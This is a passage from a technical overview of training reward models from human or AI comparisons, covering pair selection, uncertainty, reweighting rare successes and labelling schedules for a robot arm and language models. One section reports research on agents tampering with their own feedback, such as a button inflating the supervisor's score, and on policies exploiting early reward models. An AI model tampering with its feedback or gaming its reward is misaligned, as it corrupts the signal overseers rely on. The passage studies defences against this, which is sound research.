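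When successes are rare, few random pairs contain one success and one failure. If a share s of attempts succeed, the chance of such a pair is 2s(1 − s), or about 2% when s is 1%, so only about ten of 500 random comparisons would contrast the two outcomes. Someone who has already found five successes could instead compare each with 20 different failures and get 100 such pairs. But those pairs still contain only five successes, and if all five come from the same afternoon, the reward model might learn to recognise that afternoon's light instead of success.

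Many selection methods rely on the reward model's own uncertainty, often measured with an ensemble. The table shows how likely three invented networks consider it that a rater will prefer the second attempt:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dropped cups | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A dropped cup and an unfamiliar grip | 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 33 points |
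| A dropped cup and a success that all three networks score as a failure | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |

Selecting pairs with predictions near 50% doesn't distinguish between the three pairs, and selecting pairs with high disagreement finds only the one with the unfamiliar grip. Neither method would single out the pair with the unrecognised success, although its label would be the most useful. Selecting pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality would also miss it, because its predicted difference is zero. A team with such a reward model has to find the first successes some other way, for example by looking at the last camera frame of every attempt.

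In early experiments, using uncertainty to choose what to label gave disappointing results even when the reward model worked. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and labelled those on which three networks disagreed most, but this made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random selection because using disagreement slowed the reward model's updates and brought no improvement.

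Language models allow much wider contrasts, because many different models can answer the same prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 models in 12 families and asked each to favour helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. An ensemble estimated the quality of every answer and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection method used these estimates to pick two answers. A large language model then judged which was better. The team used the finished datasets to train new reward models and to train policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

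| How the method picks two answers | Gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models | Average gain of the policy on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst (DRTS) | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
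| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that selection by uncertainty did not clearly beat random selection on RewardBench 2, where they count only differences of at least 0.02 as significant. Pairing a strong answer with a weak one did beat random selection, while pairing two strong answers did worse. Always pairing answers from the same two models produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. The reward model may also have learned to recognise the larger model's style, much as a robot's reward model can learn to detect jerky movements.

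*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that near-ties are the most informative pairs, and reports consistent improvements from selecting them. The two views are easier to reconcile with a formula. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the weight w is

information = p(1 − p) × (x_A − x_B)²

where p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers A, and x is the feature that w multiplies. The first factor is largest, at 0.25, for a near-tie, and falls below 0.01 when the model is more than 99% sure. But two dropped cups have the same x, so the second factor is zero and the comparison says nothing about w. A near-tie is useful if the attempts differ in a way that matters, such as a cup set down gently at the plate's edge and one set down hard in the middle. It therefore seems sensible to begin with wide contrasts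 and move to closer ones as the reward model improves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, cautions that selection methods based on such formulas often use local approximations, and that nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

Actively selecting what to label may add little when all the candidates come from one policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), language models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote their own candidate answers during DPO training. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help when training was unstable. With one small model, training collapsed in some runs under random selection,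 which reduced average accuracy on general tests by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Active selection left that accuracy almost unchanged.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work. The results may also differ because answers from 30 models vary more than answers from one policy, which gives a selection method more to choose from. So for a single robot arm, adding attempts by older or exploring policies to the pool may matter more than the rule for choosing among them.

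A team can also choose who judges a pair. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model during training and uses its verdicts immediately to update the policy. A natural next step would be to add those verdicts to the reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that give each rater a reliability parameter and choose the pair and the rater together.

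### Judging actions without carrying them out

A rater can also judge an action that the agent proposes but does not carry out. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent samples two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, the rater judges the other, and the policy learns only from the judged action.

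Decoupled approval was designed to stop agents from benefiting when they tamper with their own feedback. Suppose an agent can press a button that adds 10 to the supervisor's score. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns the extra 10, so the agent becomes more likely to press it. With decoupled approval, the supervisor scores an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes, so on average the extra 10 favours no action. The proof assumes that tampering changes the scores of all judged actions equally.

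Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples and could alter its feedback by moving blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of the actions it carried out tampered in 18%, and the decoupled version in 6%, the same rate as an agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter. A trained network supplied the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would supply it.

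Decoupled approval doesn't add variety by itself, because the proposed and executed actions come from essentially the same policy. An arm that nearly always lets go of the cup too early will nearly always propose that too. To get more varied labels, a team would have to draw the proposals from a wider source, such as a list of possible actions. While the arm holds the cup over the bare table, the system could propose "let go now" and "move over the plate first", and a rater could approve only the second without the arm having to drop the cup.

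The rater then has to predict what an action would do, which Uesato and colleagues note is harder than judging what happened. Prediction should be feasible for actions like "move over the plate" but not for a change of two degrees in one joint. If predictions are often wrong, the reward model will learn the rater's mistakes, so it makes sense to carry out some of the safe proposals and compare the results with the labels.

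### Mixing old and new data

New labels cover the policy's current behaviour, but the only examples of behaviour it has since stopped may be in the old labels. If a robot arm that once dropped every cup now succeeds every time, discarding its early attempts would make the reward model's data one-sided again, this time with only successes.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to build the training set in each round: the latest comparisons only, all comparisons so far, and a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. Training on all comparisons worked clearly best, and the sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large as the others, so most of its advantage probably came from its size rather than from mixing old and new data. The experiment didn't test a policy that had stopped producing one kind of outcome, and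 old data should matter more in that case.

If a team keeps all its labels and samples them evenly, new labels soon make up only a small part of each training batch. After 20 rounds of 100 labels, only about 5% of a batch comes from the latest round. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses a similar imbalance in training the value function. Its method selects behaviour close to the current policy's for labelling, and draws half of each value-function batch from such behaviour and half from everything stored. The same split seems a reasonable starting point for the reward model, as long as the half drawn from everything stored still contains both successes and failures.

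### Learning from another agent's attempts

A reward model can help a policy whose attempts it never saw in training. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained one on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter language model and used it to choose among attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's average score on nine kinds of task, such as web shopping, text games and tool use, rose by 12.6 points to 74.9.

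The data came from three training environments: online shopping, simulated housework and simulated science experiments. The smaller model tried several next actions from many intermediate states and followed each one to the end of the task. The label for a state was the average result of the attempts that continued from it, and the reward model learned to predict this average.

These data almost certainly included both good and bad outcomes. The smaller model completed about 72% of its housework tasks, and averaged 61 points out of 100 on shopping and 67 on science. If it did about as well while collecting data, more than a quarter of its housework attempts failed. The search favoured promising states, which would have raised the share of successes, but it also tried several actions from each state, which would have kept some failures in the data. AgentRM is therefore evidence that a reward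 model trained on varied data can transfer to another policy, but not that one can generalise from a single kind of outcome.

The 12.6-point gain also comes from an easier use of a reward model than reinforcement learning. The larger model made five attempts at each task, and the attempt with the highest score was compared with a single attempt. The policy never trained on the scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit them. The gains were largest in housework (24 points) and science (28 points), both of which the reward model had trained on. On one unfamiliar set of tool-use tasks, the gain was only 1 point. When Xia and colleagues used the same reward model with Qwen2.5-14B, the average over all tasks rose by 7 points, but the score on another set of tool-use tasks fell from 80 to 48.

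### Balancing successes and failures

When successes are rare, a team can sample successes and failures equally often during training, or give each success more weight. A success classifier's training loss then depends much more on distinguishing the two, but the classifier's output no longer gives the true probability of success.

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of successes and failures, while only a share π of the arm's real attempts succeed. By Bayes' rule, an output of q corresponds to a true probability of

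p = πq / [πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)]

If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the correction is large:

| Output of the balanced classifier | True probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

Counting gives the same answer. Every 10,000 attempts include 100 successes and 9,900 failures. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, 90 successes and 990 failures get that score. Only 90 of those 1,080 attempts, or 8.3%, succeeded. For an arm that nearly always succeeds, the output is too low instead. If 99% of attempts succeed, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.99.

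The correction matters whenever someone reads the output as a probability, for example to estimate the success rate or to decide when an attempt counts as finished. It is less suitable for the reward itself because, although it never changes the order of two attempts, it can shrink the difference between them. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.9, for instance, differ by 0.4 before correction but by only 0.07 after it. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 4.6 from every score. If each attempt gets a single score, that constant cancels out of the advantages, so a team can use log-odds as the reward and keep the corrected probability for its reports.

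The true share π must be estimated from a random sample of the policy's normal attempts, not from attempts picked for labelling, and re-estimated as the policy improves. The formula also assumes that the successes in the training data resemble the arm's real ones, which may not be true of staged successes.

Balancing the data by reweighting adds no new information. If ten successes have to balance 990 failures, each success counts 99 times, and a network may memorise all ten. Testing on successes left out of training would reveal this. Preference comparisons don't need this reweighting, because the model predicts which of two attempts is better rather than how often attempts succeed, but they should include enough pairs that contrast a success with a failure.

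### When to refit and when to stop

Most labelling schedules start fast and slow down. Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, to get a good reward model early and still update it as the policy changed. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 of their 6,800 labels before reinforcement learning began, then refitted the reward model after every 100,000 steps. With human raters, new labels arrived only about every six hours, or about every 1.2 million training steps.

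A schedule that labels fewer attempts over time could work badly for a robot arm that has only failed so far. If the arm first succeeds in the second week, most of the labelling budget may already have gone on dropped cups. It would be better to hold back some of the budget, perhaps a third, until that first success.

New labels can also show when to refit the reward model. Before adding them to the training data, the team can measure how well the current model predicts them. If its error is clearly higher than on older held-out labels, it needs refitting now. A low error is less informative, because the always-failing arm's labels are easy to predict. The first example of a new outcome should therefore prompt a refit even if the average error is low. After each refit, the team should rescore any stored attempts that the policy still learns from.

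The policy may not recover from a bad early reward model, even after the reward model improves. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model in their Atari experiments on some initial comparisons before letting the policy learn from it. Wolf and colleagues found that policies carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover once they had exploited an early reward model. Restarting from the initial policy in every round was more reliable, although it limits how far the policy can improve. On a robot, where each restart takes days of practice, it may be a better compromise to return to a copy of the policy saved before it began exploiting the reward model.

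No fixed number of labels is enough for every task. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, agents did best with the largest label budget in more than half of the nine games. It is reasonable to stop labelling when the success-failure gap on the probe set has stopped growing over two or three refits, the reward model predicts new labels of both outcomes well, and the policy has stopped changing. If the policy is still training, labelling should continue at a low rate to catch new errors. Anyone who later trains a new policy on the finished reward model should first run the relearning test or start labelling again.
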